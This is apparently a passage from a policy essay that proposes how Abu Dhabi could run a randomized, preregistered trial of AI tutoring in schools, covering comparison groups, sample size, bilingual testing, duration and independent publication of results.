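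The study would also need a fair comparison group. Education officials could choose at random which schools start in September 2027 and which start a year later, then test students at all of them in June 2028. Every school would eventually get the software. Schools that start later should have equal lesson time and similar teacher training in the meantime, to avoid the problem in Nigeria.

Many students in the comparison group would still use chatbots at home, so the study would measure what guided use at school adds to students' existing habits. The authorities need to know this before paying for guided use.

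A trial in Abu Dhabi would need roughly 192 classes, four times as many as the Sierra Leone trial's 48, to halve the width of the confidence interval. Abu Dhabi's education department already runs AI lessons in more than 170 private schools, so it could probably find enough classes.

Students in the UAE learn in both Arabic and English, so the study should test both. A model that explains photosynthesis well in English may be less clear in Arabic, or use different terms from the textbook. Written Arabic also differs considerably from the dialects children speak at home. If ChatGPT corrects every sentence, a student could hand in excellent formal Arabic without learning to write it, so the exam should include unaided writing.

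The study should last at least a full school year, with another test after the summer holidays. In Sierra Leone, students rushed to the Gemini lessons, but some of that excitement would probably fade. OpenAI may replace the model during the year, so the researchers should record which version each class used. They should report results separately for weaker students and ask all students about their motivation, which fell in the Turkish trial of AI for teachers.

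The researchers should publish their plan before they begin and be free to publish whatever they find. In its November report, OpenAI itself recommends independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse and accepts that usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. Abu Dhabi could write that condition into any contract with OpenAI or Inception42 before the first school starts.
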